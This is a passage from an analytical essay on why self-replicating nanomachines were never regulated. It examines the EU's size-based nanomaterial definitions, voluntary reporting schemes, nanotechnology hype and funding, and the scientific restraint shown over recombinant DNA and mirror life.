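Scientists could have had reasons other than protecting their grants for wanting a line between nanoparticles and nanobots. The Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology* quotes the historian Patrick McCray, who describes the dispute as one about definitions and boundaries, including the boundary between present-day science and exploratory engineering. Smalley thought like a chemist, for whom reactions are messy and often go wrong. Drexler thought more like a computer scientist, who can reasonably assume that parts will work as specified. Each could therefore sincerely believe that the other had missed the point.

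The Foresight Institute has claimed that Smalley attacked molecular manufacturing because Joy's essay threatened government funding. That may be partly true, but Smalley's question about which chemical reactions would work without water was a good one whatever his motive. The Foresight Institute has also conceded that Drexler's picture of grey goo was a major obstacle to scientists taking his proposal seriously. Drexler agrees that the popular images were full of nonsense, and says it was natural for researchers to dislike them.

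There were also practical reasons for separation. A toxicologist who studies how nanotubes affect the lungs has no special knowledge of replicators, and a safety inspector needs different powers for each. Even Reynolds, writing before his quarrel with Modzelewski turned nasty, charitably interpreted the industry's position as the view that people should get the Wright brothers' aeroplane built before worrying about intercontinental missiles.

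All of this justifies having two subjects, but not dropping one of them. Keiper replied that if Smalley and Modzelewski thought Drexler's ideas were fantasies, they should have welcomed a study that could disprove them. A feasibility study would have cost very little compared with the research programme, and it would have been a better place than a trade magazine to settle questions about chemistry.

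The Bundestag's 2004 study poses a more serious difficulty for the redefinition view because it openly discussed self-replicating nanorobots. The redefinition had not kept replicators out of discussion in Germany, at least among legislators, and still no law on them followed. Losing the word cannot have been the decisive obstacle, since a government could have written a rule about "autonomous replicators" without using the word "nanotechnology".

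The redefinition view does better as an explanation of what governments regulated instead.

### How a size became a legal test

In 2008 the European Commission reviewed EU law and concluded that existing rules covered the risks of nanomaterials in principle, although none mentioned nanomaterials by name. The European Parliament was not satisfied, and in 2009 it asked for a comprehensive, science-based definition. The *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* supplied one for use in legislation and research programmes.

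Under the definition, a material is a nanomaterial if half or more of its particles, by number, have at least one external dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres. It may be natural, manufactured or an accidental by-product such as welding fumes. The Recommendation says that the definition should rest on size alone, "without regard to hazard or risk", and it omits the Initiative's condition about unique phenomena.

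Neither the 100-nanometre limit nor the 50 per cent threshold came from toxicology. The Commission's scientific advisers found no evidence that 100 nanometres was the right upper limit, though it was the customary one. They had suggested a threshold of 0.15 per cent for the share of small particles, roughly the part of a bell curve more than three standard deviations below the average. The Commission thought this would cover far too many materials and chose 50 per cent, but allowed legislators to use a threshold as low as 1 per cent where they were concerned about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness. Even under the adopted definition, the Nanotechnology Industries Association reported early estimates that half of all materials in use would count as nanomaterials.

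Unlike the EU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also counts solid objects with internal or surface structure at the nanoscale, such as some ceramics, as nanomaterials. The Foresight Institute took part in the ISO work and tried to get Drexler's machines included. Its delegate, David Forrest, pointed the drafters to the definition in *Nanosystems*. The proposed hierarchy of terms did include a branch for "nanosystems", but the group responsible passed it back to its parent group, which was to recruit people with the necessary expertise. Forrest also objected that the drafters had distorted the terms "top down" and "bottom up", and he edited the Wikipedia page on those terms himself.

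The European Commission promised to review its definition by December 2014 and issued the new version in June 2022. Its *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) explains the changes. A nanomaterial must now consist of solid particles, not merely contain them, and single molecules do not count as particles. Particles in clumps count separately only if a laboratory can identify them. A general rule for very thin fibres and plates replaces the special mention of carbon nanotubes and graphene. The threshold is now 50 per cent in all cases.

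Campaign groups objected most to fixing the threshold at 50 per cent. The Commission's staff answered that this figure followed the convention of naming a material after its main component, and that there was no scientific rationale for a lower limit. ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and workplace safety, called the new definition too restrictive and warned that it could weaken health and environmental protection.

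The definition matters because other laws base duties on it. Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it. Since January 2020, companies have also had to describe any "nanoforms" of the substance, including their particle size, shape and surface treatment, and assess their safety. *European Commission Expands Nanomaterials Definition* (2022), a notice to clients from the consultancy Exponent, warned that the revised definition could require further measurements and updated registrations.

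### Two schemes that few companies joined

Before they wrote binding rules, Britain and the United States asked companies to volunteer information. Britain's environment department ran a scheme from September 2006 to September 2008 for anyone making or using engineered nanoscale materials, and received 13 submissions.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. Companies could submit information they already had under a basic programme, or help produce new test data under an in-depth one. About 30 companies submitted information to the basic programme, and four agreed to join the in-depth one. The agency estimated that around nine in ten of the nanoscale materials on the market had gone unreported.

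The schemes are a fair test of soft law because, unlike the Foresight Guidelines, they came from governments, concerned products that companies were already selling, and involved little more than paperwork. But reporting might reveal something useful to a company's competitors or draw a regulator's attention, and there was no penalty for not reporting. When a company did not report, officials could not tell whether it had no nanomaterials or preferred not to discuss them.

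In January 2017 the EPA made reporting compulsory. Its rule required companies to report once on nanoscale substances they had made or processed in the previous three years, and to report new ones before starting production. They had to say what they knew about volumes, uses, exposure and health effects, but did not have to do new tests. The rule applies to solids with particles between 1 and 100 nanometres that have unique and novel properties because of their size. It exempts a substance if less than 1 per cent of its particles, by weight, are that small.

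### One powder, several answers

Counting particles and weighing them can give very different results. For example, a sample of 100 solid spheres of one material might contain 60 that are 50 nanometres across and 40 that are 300 nanometres across.

By number, 60 per cent of the particles are in the nanoscale range. A sphere's mass grows with the cube of its diameter, so each large sphere weighs 6³, or 216, times as much as a small one. The small spheres' share of the weight is therefore

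60 / (60 + 40 × 216) = 60 / 8,700 ≈ 0.7 per cent

The Commission also allowed a shortcut based on surface area, because small particles have more surface for their volume. For spheres of different diameters d, the ratio of total surface to total volume is

6 × Σd² / Σd³

The Recommendation of 2011 treated any material with more than 60 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre as a nanomaterial. A powder made only of 100-nanometre spheres has exactly that much surface, while the mixed powder has about 21 square metres per cubic centimetre. In 2022 the Commission kept only a lower limit, below which a material is not a nanomaterial.

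| Test | Figure for the powder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition, 50 per cent by number | 60 per cent | A nanomaterial |
| Scientific advisers' threshold, 0.15 per cent by number | 60 per cent | A nanomaterial |
| Surface test of 2011, above 60 m² per cm³ | 21 | Not shown to be a nanomaterial, but the count takes priority |
| Surface test of 2022, below 6 m² per cm³ | 21 | Not ruled out, so the laboratory must count |
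| European trade unions' proposal, 80 per cent | 60 per cent | A mixture of nanoform and ordinary material |
| US reporting rule, 1 per cent by weight | 0.7 per cent | No report required |

If the manufacturer filters out 25 of the small spheres, the powder loses about 0.3 per cent of its weight, and small spheres make up 35 of the remaining 75 particles, or 47 per cent. The powder is no longer a nanomaterial in the EU, though a worker who breathes it in still inhales nanoparticles.

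When particles clump, the answer also depends on the laboratory's instruments. If the 60 small spheres fuse into three lumps, each wider than 100 nanometres, an instrument that measures whole lumps finds 43 particles and no nanomaterial. A good electron microscope may show the 60 spheres inside the lumps, which brings the figure back to 60 per cent. If no method can distinguish the spheres, the 2022 definition does not require anyone to count them.

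The definition gives an equally odd result for Drexler's assemblers. He estimated that a bare assembler would have 150 million atoms. A solid diamond cube with that many atoms is about 95 nanometres on each side, so a powder of such cubes would be a nanomaterial. With the billion atoms he allowed as a margin, each cube would be about 180 nanometres wide and the powder would fall outside the definition. Whether the cubes could copy themselves would not affect their classification. Their owner also would not have to register them under REACH until production reached a tonne a year. A population that doubles every 17 minutes would reach a tonne 17 minutes after reaching half a tonne.

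This shows how completely the new meaning had replaced the old one. It is not a criticism of these laws as laws about dust, since nobody designed them for replicators.

### Did arguments about definitions delay the rules?

Problems with the 2011 definition caused some delay in Europe. The Commission's staff wrote that its weak points, together with the prospect of a revision, "slowed down further uptake in other pieces of legislation". Legislators had little reason to adopt a definition that might soon change, and the revision arrived more than seven years late. Measurement is still difficult, and the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, has had to produce two reference materials to help laboratories measure particle size correctly. It notes that the 2011 definition remains in use in existing laws.

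But legislators wrote several rules for particular sectors without waiting for a common definition. The EU's 2009 cosmetics law had its own definition, limited to manufactured materials that don't dissolve or break down in the body. The European Commission later said it issued the 2011 Recommendation partly because more and more laws already contained provisions on nanomaterials and needed consistent terms. Premium Beauty News, a trade publication, reported that the older definitions would continue to apply in their own sectors until legislators changed them.

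In the United States the delay had other causes. The political scientist Bosso (2016) reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology in *Settling into the midstream* and found confusion about whether regulators were supposed to govern a material's composition, its unusual properties or its use. He expected use to become the basis for regulation. A nanoscale coating that kills microbes is a pesticide under existing law, and a particle that carries medicine to the brain is a drug.

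Bosso put most of the blame on old statutes and a divided Congress. The main American law on chemicals, passed in 1976, exempted some 62,000 substances already on the market from systematic testing and let companies keep much of their data confidential. After a court narrowed the EPA's powers over asbestos in 1991, the agency stopped trying to use the law to take substances off the market. An attempt at reform collapsed when Republicans won the House in 2010, and Congress did not pass a reform until 2016. None of these problems arose from a dispute over how to define nanotechnology by size. In 2011 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency had enough legal authority over nanomaterials but lacked the information and procedures to use it well.

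Surber doubts that governance simply lags behind technology. In his view, European governments have wanted both safety and a profitable new industry, and have had to manage the conflict between them. That conflict helps explain many of the arguments about definitions. The dispute over 0.15 per cent or 50 per cent was about how many companies should bear the costs, so better microscopes could not have settled it.

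Vague definitions also cause problems. Surber cites a survey in which estimates of nanoscale silica production ranged from under one tonne a year to more than 100,000, because people disagreed about which silica counted as nanoscale. Regulators can hardly judge whether workers' exposure is high or low if they don't know how much of the material exists.

Replicators were easier to define than nanomaterials. The Foresight Guidelines' two-part test, based on machinery and instructions, required no threshold or microscope. There would have been disputes over some cases, such as broadcast designs, but fewer than there have been over whether pigments count as nanomaterials. Governments still wrote rules for nanomaterials and none for replicators, probably because companies were already selling nanomaterials and nobody could build a replicator.

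## The view that hype discredited the warnings

The people who gave the loudest warnings about self-replicating machines were often the same people who promised the most from them. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that assemblers would let people "remake our world or destroy it". According to the hype explanation of the stall, visionaries made nanotechnology exciting by describing machines that might cure disease or consume the biosphere. Officials and scientists used that excitement to win research money but left out the danger. As years passed without an assembler, people who had stopped expecting the benefits saw no reason to fear a catastrophe either. This rise and fall of expectations is called a hype cycle.

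Much of this happened, but leading scientists rejected the danger while expectations were still rising, well before anyone had reason to be disappointed.

### Promise and danger from the same people

Mody (2004) points out in *Small, but Determined* that Drexler came to molecular nanotechnology as a futurist, not as a working chemist or physicist. At MIT he became a protégé of Gerard O'Neill, who promoted space travel, and Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. Futurists ask what a technology could eventually do, so they have as much reason to describe its disasters as its benefits.

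The physicist Richard Jones, who argued against Drexler's approach, found it curious that the keenest believers in radical nanotechnology did most to publicise its worst possible results. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), he connects this with Nordmann's criticism of speculative ethics. Someone who asks how to stop nanobots from eating the biosphere has already assumed that nanobots will work, so the warning also promotes the technology. Jones thinks the fears gave mainstream scientists a strong reason to argue in public that Drexler's machines were impossible.

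Mody also argues that when advocates say a technology is certain to arrive, they attract researchers, companies and funders, whose work makes its arrival more likely. On this view, Joy's call to relinquish nanotechnology threatened this process by giving the same people a reason to stay away.

### What officials kept

The brochure that accompanied the National Nanotechnology Initiative promised "unprecedented control over the material world" and a greater effect on society than the silicon chip had. Joy's essay appeared a few months after the initiative's launch. According to *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005), the field's supporters tried from the outset to discredit the essay. Some said that self-replicating nanobots were impossible, and others said that nobody could stop the research, so people would have to learn to deal with the results.

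Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that the technical objections do not explain how fiercely scientists attacked Joy and Drexler. If uncontrollable replicators were possible, there would be a good case for giving up some research. Most scientists found giving up research unthinkable, so they had to believe the replicators were impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz admit that this is speculation, and their explanation doesn't address Smalley's questions about chemistry. But it would explain why so few people took the middle position, that replicators were unlikely but still worth taking precautions against.

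People could reject assemblers without expecting less of nanotechnology. Smalley, for example, told Congress that the field would matter at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and man-made polymers combined. He was quoting, with approval, Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation, a leading architect of the Initiative.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, collected many such claims and found that enthusiasts often changed how they described nanotechnology to suit their purpose. They called it revolutionary when they asked for support, and one government report said it would change almost every man-made object within a century. But when the public became nervous, they called it familiar, pointing out that car tyres had contained nanoscale carbon for decades and that Roman glassmakers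 had used metal nanoparticles in the fourth century.

Enthusiasts also called the technology inevitable when somebody proposed to regulate it, and precarious when they wanted research grants or friendlier laws. They could try to reconcile these claims by saying that someone was bound to develop it, but their own country might miss the profits. Sparrow doubts that this works, because each country's research contributes to the world's. If laws or public hostility can stop research in one place, the technology's future is less certain everywhere.

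Most enthusiasts used only one claim from each pair, so Sparrow does not accuse them all of contradiction, and he accepts that careful versions of the claims might be compatible. The contradictions still had practical effects, because a person who has just heard that nanotechnology is in car tyres will find it strange to worry that it might consume the planet. Supporters also noted that people already inhale nanoparticles from diesel engines, which was a poor reason to relax about particles, because some of those particles kill thousands of city dwellers every year.

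### A trillion dollars

Congress provided $464 million for the Initiative in fiscal 2001, its first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The total grew to $989 million in 2004 and $1.9 billion in 2010. The Initiative has no central fund, so these figures are the sum of what each agency reports spending on nanotechnology. Some of the growth may therefore be existing research relabelled as nanotechnology. Bennett and Sarewitz think such relabelling almost certainly happened in grant proposals and journal articles too.

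The best-known forecast, from a National Science Foundation workshop report in 2000, put the world market at $1 trillion a year by 2015. Lab Manager's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available* recounts that critics challenged it because the products did not yet exist. People repeated the figure for years in grant applications and policy documents, sometimes carelessly. Supporters usually said the industry would need about two million workers, but a consultants' paper quoted in Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* gave the number as 200 million.

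Forecasters could reach such totals by counting the full price of any product that nanotechnology had improved. If a $30,000 car has a scratch-resistant coating containing $10 worth of nanoparticles, this method adds $30,000 to the market total. Nanowerk gives two forecasts for 2010 by the consulting firm Lux Research: $3.6 billion for nanomaterials themselves and about $1,500 billion, more than 400 times as much, for everything they affected.

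Later estimates differ just as widely. *The long view of nanotechnology development* (Roco, 2011) put the world market at about $250 billion in 2009. The Congressional Research Service cites a Lux estimate of $731 billion for 2012, while IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* reported a forecast of only $26 billion in sales for 2015. The National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* reports that private nanotechnology companies earned nearly $1 trillion, but over the whole period from 2002 to 2022.

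It was hard to show that the trillion-dollar forecast had failed because there were so many ways to count the market. The forecast also had nothing to do with assemblers. The Foresight Institute's *Realism on the size of nanotechnology market* notes that market reports left out molecular manufacturing because nobody could put a value on it. An official could therefore consistently believe the forecast and doubt the replicators. But he could not reasonably dismiss the replicators just for being speculative, because the forecast was speculative too.

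### Did disappointment come first?

If disappointment discredited the warnings, interest in nanotechnology should have fallen before officials rejected them. Bennett and Sarewitz counted mentions of "nanotechnology" in a large database of newspapers and magazines. The table lists their counts alongside federal spending and the main decisions about replicators.

| Year | Press mentions | Federal spending (fiscal year) | What happened to the warnings |
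|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 183 | – | The Monterey workshop starts work on the Foresight Guidelines |
| 2000 | 423 | – | Joy calls for relinquishment |
| 2001 | – | $464 million | Smalley writes that self-replicating nanobots are impossible |
| 2003 | More than 1,750 | $760 million | Congress drops the study of molecular manufacturing but keeps a list of questions about replicators |
| 2006 | – | $1,351 million | The National Research Council's committee calls an assessment of standards premature |
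| 2010 | – | $1,913 million | – |

A loss of interest in nanotechnology cannot explain decisions that came before it. Press mentions rose more than ninefold between 1999 and 2003, and Smalley and Congress acted during that boom. The counts end in 2003, so they cannot show when attention peaked, but spending was still growing when the committee declined to assess replicators in 2006. Jones, writing in 2011, thought that nanotechnology's star was perhaps fading by then.

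Interest in replicators may have fallen sooner. Bennett and Sarewitz report that, after the initial attention to Joy's essay, scientific criticism kept his scenario out of most mainstream discussion. If so, interest fell because of that criticism and failed predictions had little to do with it, since even the optimistic dates for assemblers in the 2007 scenarios had not yet passed.

Molecular electronics, the attempt to build circuits from single molecules, shows that scientists can forgive a great deal of hype. Jones describes its history as repeated waves of excitement and disillusionment. In 1992 the physicist John Hopfield complained of "an excess of imagination and a deficiency of accomplishment". The field remained an accepted part of nanotechnology even after Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs, whose celebrated papers had seemed to fulfil its promise, was found to have made up his data.

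Perhaps scientists were more patient with molecular electronics than with assemblers because nobody was asking them to give it up for fear that it would destroy the world, though one comparison can't prove this. Drexler was also an outsider. Jones notes that he had a doctorate from MIT but had never joined the relevant scientific communities, and that people associated him with fringe movements such as cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them.

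Hype also did not discredit every warning. Concern about inhaled nanoparticles grew in the same years, and governments eventually wrote rules for them. Those particles already existed, whereas much of what the public knew about replicators came from fiction. Bennett and Sarewitz count at least 37 science-fiction novels about nanotechnology between 1985 and 2000. These novels probably made it easier for the 2006 committee to set replicators aside.

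### What the excitement paid for

Publicity also helped people who wanted precautions. Bennett and Sarewitz see the social and ethical clauses of the 2003 Act as a response to the debate that began around the time of Joy's essay. Without that debate, Congress might never have listed self-replicating machines as a subject for study.

Bennett and Sarewitz spoke to the staff who drafted the bill and found that some clauses depended on individual legislators. Congress usually passes science bills by unanimous consent, so one member can block them. A Democratic representative used this leverage to add public discussions, such as citizens' panels, although Republican staff and the Bush administration opposed them. The clause about artificial intelligence also reflected one representative's concerns.

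Research on social effects started late and stayed small. In the Initiative's first four years, the National Science Foundation spent about $10 million on it, less than 0.4 per cent of the roughly $2.7 billion in federal nanotechnology spending. The law had required the Human Genome Project to spend 5 per cent of its budget on such questions. At that rate, research on nanotechnology's social effects would have received about $135 million.

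Bennett and Sarewitz, who study science policy, put some of the blame on their own profession. Scholars of science and society had largely ignored nanotechnology until federal grants for studying it appeared in about 2001, 15 years after *Engines of Creation*. By then the public argument was between Joy, who wanted to stop, and officials who wanted to go faster. If scholars had started earlier, people with no stake in molecular manufacturing might have made more proposals between those positions, such as the safeguards in the Foresight Guidelines.

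Alarm had a similar effect in Britain. According to Jones, Prince Charles started a public debate by speaking out about nanotechnology, and the government responded by commissioning the 2004 study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The two academies wanted the public to discuss the technology before opinions hardened. At least one such discussion, on nanomedicine, influenced which research a public agency funded. The excitement and fear therefore led to hearings, studies and a little money, but not to any rule about replicators.

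### How the label faded

The House passed the 2003 Act by 405 votes to 19, and the Senate passed it unanimously. The Act authorised spending through 2008. That year the House voted 407 to 6 to renew it, but the Senate did not act, and several later attempts also failed. Research continued because Congress funds the agencies separately.

In August 2023 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended that the President work with Congress to sunset or substantially revise the Act. PCAST's *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023) gives the field's maturity as the reason. By then, agencies tended to ask for a better battery or vaccine and let researchers decide whether nanotechnology would help. PCAST wanted the agencies to keep coordinating their work, but thought the government could end the reviews the Act requires, which cost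 up to $2 million each.

Nanotechnology still produced useful products, which is not how a hype cycle is supposed to end. PCAST pointed to computer chips and to the fatty nanoparticles that carry the active ingredient in some COVID-19 vaccines, although it conceded that nanomedicine as a whole had fallen well short of the visions of around 2000. Tim Harper, in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, accepts that there were inflated forecasts and companies with little revenue, but considers the story of a burst bubble misleading. He argues that nanotechnology was never a single field, so the useful parts could survive after the word lost its glamour.

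The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* disagreed with PCAST about ending the Act. The review called for Congress to revise the Act within two years and rename the programme the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure, with a focus on shared laboratories, equipment and staff. It listed the belief that nanotechnology is mature among the barriers to keeping American leadership.

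In April 2026 the Act was still in force and officials were considering these recommendations, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). Spending had reached $2.25 billion in 2024, more than in 2010 without adjusting for inflation. The President requested $1.45 billion for 2026, nearly a third less than the estimate for 2025. His request would cut spending on "responsible development", which includes research on health and safety, from $49 million to less than $16 million.

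## Two self-replicating technologies for which scientists agreed on restraint

Biologists have twice agreed to restrain work on something that could copy itself before it had harmed anyone. In the 1970s they paused some work on recombinant DNA and then accepted rules for it. Since 2024, many have urged one another not to create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. The Foresight Guidelines took recombinant DNA as their model, but mirror life is the closer match for the assembler because neither exists. If it were impossible to govern a self-replicating hazard early, both attempts should have failed.

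### Recombinant DNA: a pause that ended in rules

By 1972, researchers could cut up DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into a molecule that bacteria would copy in huge numbers. Some worried about what the copies might do. Lewis gives the example of genes from a cancer-causing virus multiplying in bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that looked most dangerous until they could discuss them at an international meeting.

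The meeting took place at Asilomar over three days in February 1975, with journalists present. According to Lewis, most of the scientists expected little danger from most of the experiments, but they had little data and did not want to risk being catastrophically wrong. They agreed to require stricter precautions for the kinds of experiments they judged more hazardous.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned this idea into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest microbes, and three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the second biological level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA under outside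 conditions. A litre of dense culture holds about 10¹² bacteria, so some 10,000 might still do so, and researchers needed the physical barriers as well. The guidelines also ruled out a few kinds of experiment.

The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it funded the research. A university that ignored them risked losing its grants, but a company spending its own money did not. In *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a National Academies workshop record, the law professor Alta Charo recalls that some states and even cities regulated or prohibited certain research before the federal government did. Lewis thinks the scientists' example helped convince Congress that it didn't need to add its own restrictions. The NIH rules were therefore something between soft law and a statute. ORF Middle East credits Asilomar with influencing the system of biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

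As evidence accumulated, the NIH relaxed or dropped most of the rules, until people could legally do some of the experiments in a basement. Lewis knew of no documented harm to public health from recombinant DNA in the 34 years after Asilomar. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes the biologist James Watson, who had complained about deferring research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers", and as far as anyone can tell, he was right to doubt the danger.

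Nobody knows whether the containment would have held a really dangerous organism, because no such organism was involved. But scientists accepted expensive rules on thin evidence, and the rules did not become permanent once the evidence improved, though people often fear that early regulation will. It helped that the scientists badly wanted to resume their work, and agreeing on precautions allowed them to.

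### What a mirror organism might do

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, along with everything else in the cell. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce such an organism, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once. Scientists might eventually be able to build one in a laboratory.

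In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues concluded that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species. Immune systems, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so bacteria made of mirror-image molecules might escape many of these defences. Doctors might be able to protect some patients, but treating all forests and oceans would be impossible. The researchers called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was probably at least ten years away.

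Adamala and colleagues also considered whether engineers could make a safe version that depends on a substance not found in nature. This applies the vitamin architecture of the Foresight Guidelines to a living cell. They concluded that it could not guarantee safety, because evolution or human error could defeat it, and someone who had the organism could deliberately remove the safeguard. They concluded that nobody should make mirror bacteria, even with such safeguards.

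The Foresight Guidelines covered a similar list of failures but favored safe design over prohibition. One reason for the difference is probably that Drexler's assemblers were supposed to transform almost every industry, while mirror bacteria offered a smaller benefit. They might make mirror-image medicines, which last longer in the body because its enzymes cannot easily break them down, but chemists can make those medicines in other ways.

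### From a warning to refusals

The worry predates 2024. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, cites a letter that *Science* printed in 1992, which said that the makers of mirror life should consider its immunity to attack "in detail before getting started". For the next three decades nobody thoroughly assessed the risk, while public agencies in the United States, China and Europe funded work toward mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave about $4 million to a team that hoped to build and "safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

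Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, was a member of that team. She told Zadeh that she had changed her mind gradually and that nobody had ordered her to stop. In December 2024 she was the first author of the warning in *Science*, which 38 scientists signed, including two Nobel laureates. A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning. Most of the 38 had initially doubted the danger, and some had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria.

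The signatories asked governments not to permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and asked funders to say that they will not pay for it. They also asked that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and that officials consider monitoring sales of the chemical building blocks. They wanted no new restrictions on the study of individual mirror molecules or on most work with synthetic cells.

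Scientists discussed the proposal at several meetings in 2025. At a conference held at Asilomar fifty years after the first, they endorsed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. By April, according to Zadeh, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for governance to prevent it. A meeting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris added support. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) report in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings. In September, scientists met in Manchester to discuss which steps toward a mirror organism to forbid, at what Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025) describes as an annual conference on engineering synthetic life.

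UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Charo pointed out that it has no means of enforcing one.

Funders have done more than anyone else to put the warning into practice. Ireland reports that several US funders have either said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life or told synthetic biologists to avoid enabling it. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, took a weaker step in October 2025 by adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

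In February 2026 the World Health Organization warned that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, but said that mirror molecules were not a focus of concern. It referred governments to its existing framework for risky biological research and did not propose a ban. *Mirror Life*, a paper from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for more, including a dedicated international forum to define red lines before anyone can build a mirror organism.

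That was still the position in late 2026. In February, Ireland saw no sign of a moratorium on direct research, and many of the scientists expected to meet again in Singapore in the autumn to discuss red lines. In November, DocCheck's German medical article *In Deckung, Spiegelkeim!* (2026) noted that mirror bacteria still did not exist, although *The Lancet* had just listed them with obesity and the climate crisis among the major threats to humanity. The same month, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described research that might make it possible to detect mirror bacteria.

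Few people outside biology noticed any of this. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh that she had expected a public outcry and was shocked when none came. At a large synthetic biology event in Paris in October 2025, most of an audience that had come to hear about mirror life knew little or nothing about it. Grey goo, by contrast, had appeared in novels and films. Evidently a warning can reach the people who control research money without first attracting public attention, and it may reach them more easily that way.

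### Disagreement about where to stop

Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, thinks scientists should at least be able to agree not to do research that leads directly to mirror life. He told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium on it. Researchers find it much harder to agree about the earlier steps, which may have other uses.

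Most of the argument is about the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror proteins cheaply for drug research. It would also bring a self-copying mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who has warned against hasty bans, has worked on a mirror ribosome for a decade and wrote in 2025 that his laboratory was still years away. John Glass, one of the 38 scientists, believes a working one would shorten the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years for creating mirror life. Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if its makers never put it into a cell.

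Other critics doubt the hazard itself. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, argues that a mirror organism would do badly in a world full of well-adapted competitors and food it could not use. He also fears that rules written 25 years too soon will block useful discoveries. Even so, he said that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, according to the National Academies' summary of the 2025 workshop. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported another scientist's objection that the warning had said too little about possible immune responses and existing drugs.

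Researchers could answer some of these questions without making anything dangerous. Computer simulations by Fady's organisation suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. The evidence on immunity is weaker, and Fady wants laboratories to test it next. Ellington's objection about food and competition is harder to settle, because it depends on how a whole organism would behave in soil or seawater.

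There is also disagreement about whether to act now. One participant in the National Academies' workshop thought it premature to identify measures to reduce the risk. Others were no longer debating whether to proceed at all. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), an account of a meeting partly supported by an NIH grant, says that the discussion there was about how governance might develop alongside the science.

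Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe has heard many people say that it is too early. She asks them what signs would show that it no longer was, and who is responsible for watching for them. The National Research Council's committee left the same question open for molecular manufacturing in 2006. For mirror life, RAND has been working on an answer by assessing which technical milestones might help someone build it.

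Some critics object to who funds the warnings about mirror biology. One funder is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the organiser of much of the debate. Coefficient Giving has links to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, and Zadeh suggests that longtermists may take a slim chance of catastrophe more seriously than others would. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), a report from a Geneva foundation, raises the question of whose worldviews are setting the agenda. The question is fair, but it does not show that the biology is wrong. The German committee's review is better evidence on that point because it examined the analysis itself.

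### How the three cases compare

| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Scientists who did the work | Scientists, some of whom had hoped to do the work | The technology's main advocate, then Joy and other outsiders |
| Could anyone test the hazard? | Yes, by experiment | Partly, by using mirror molecules | Hardly, since no part of an assembler existed |
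| Was the definition narrow? | Yes, by type of experiment | Yes for the organism, but people dispute the earlier steps | Yes for autonomous replicators, no in Howard's treaties |
| Money at stake | A new industry, which the rules allowed to go ahead | Little for the organism, more for mirror molecules | Billions in research grants and vast forecasts |
| Who could enforce | The NIH, through its grants, and some states and cities | Funders and publishers | Funding agencies, but they did not try |

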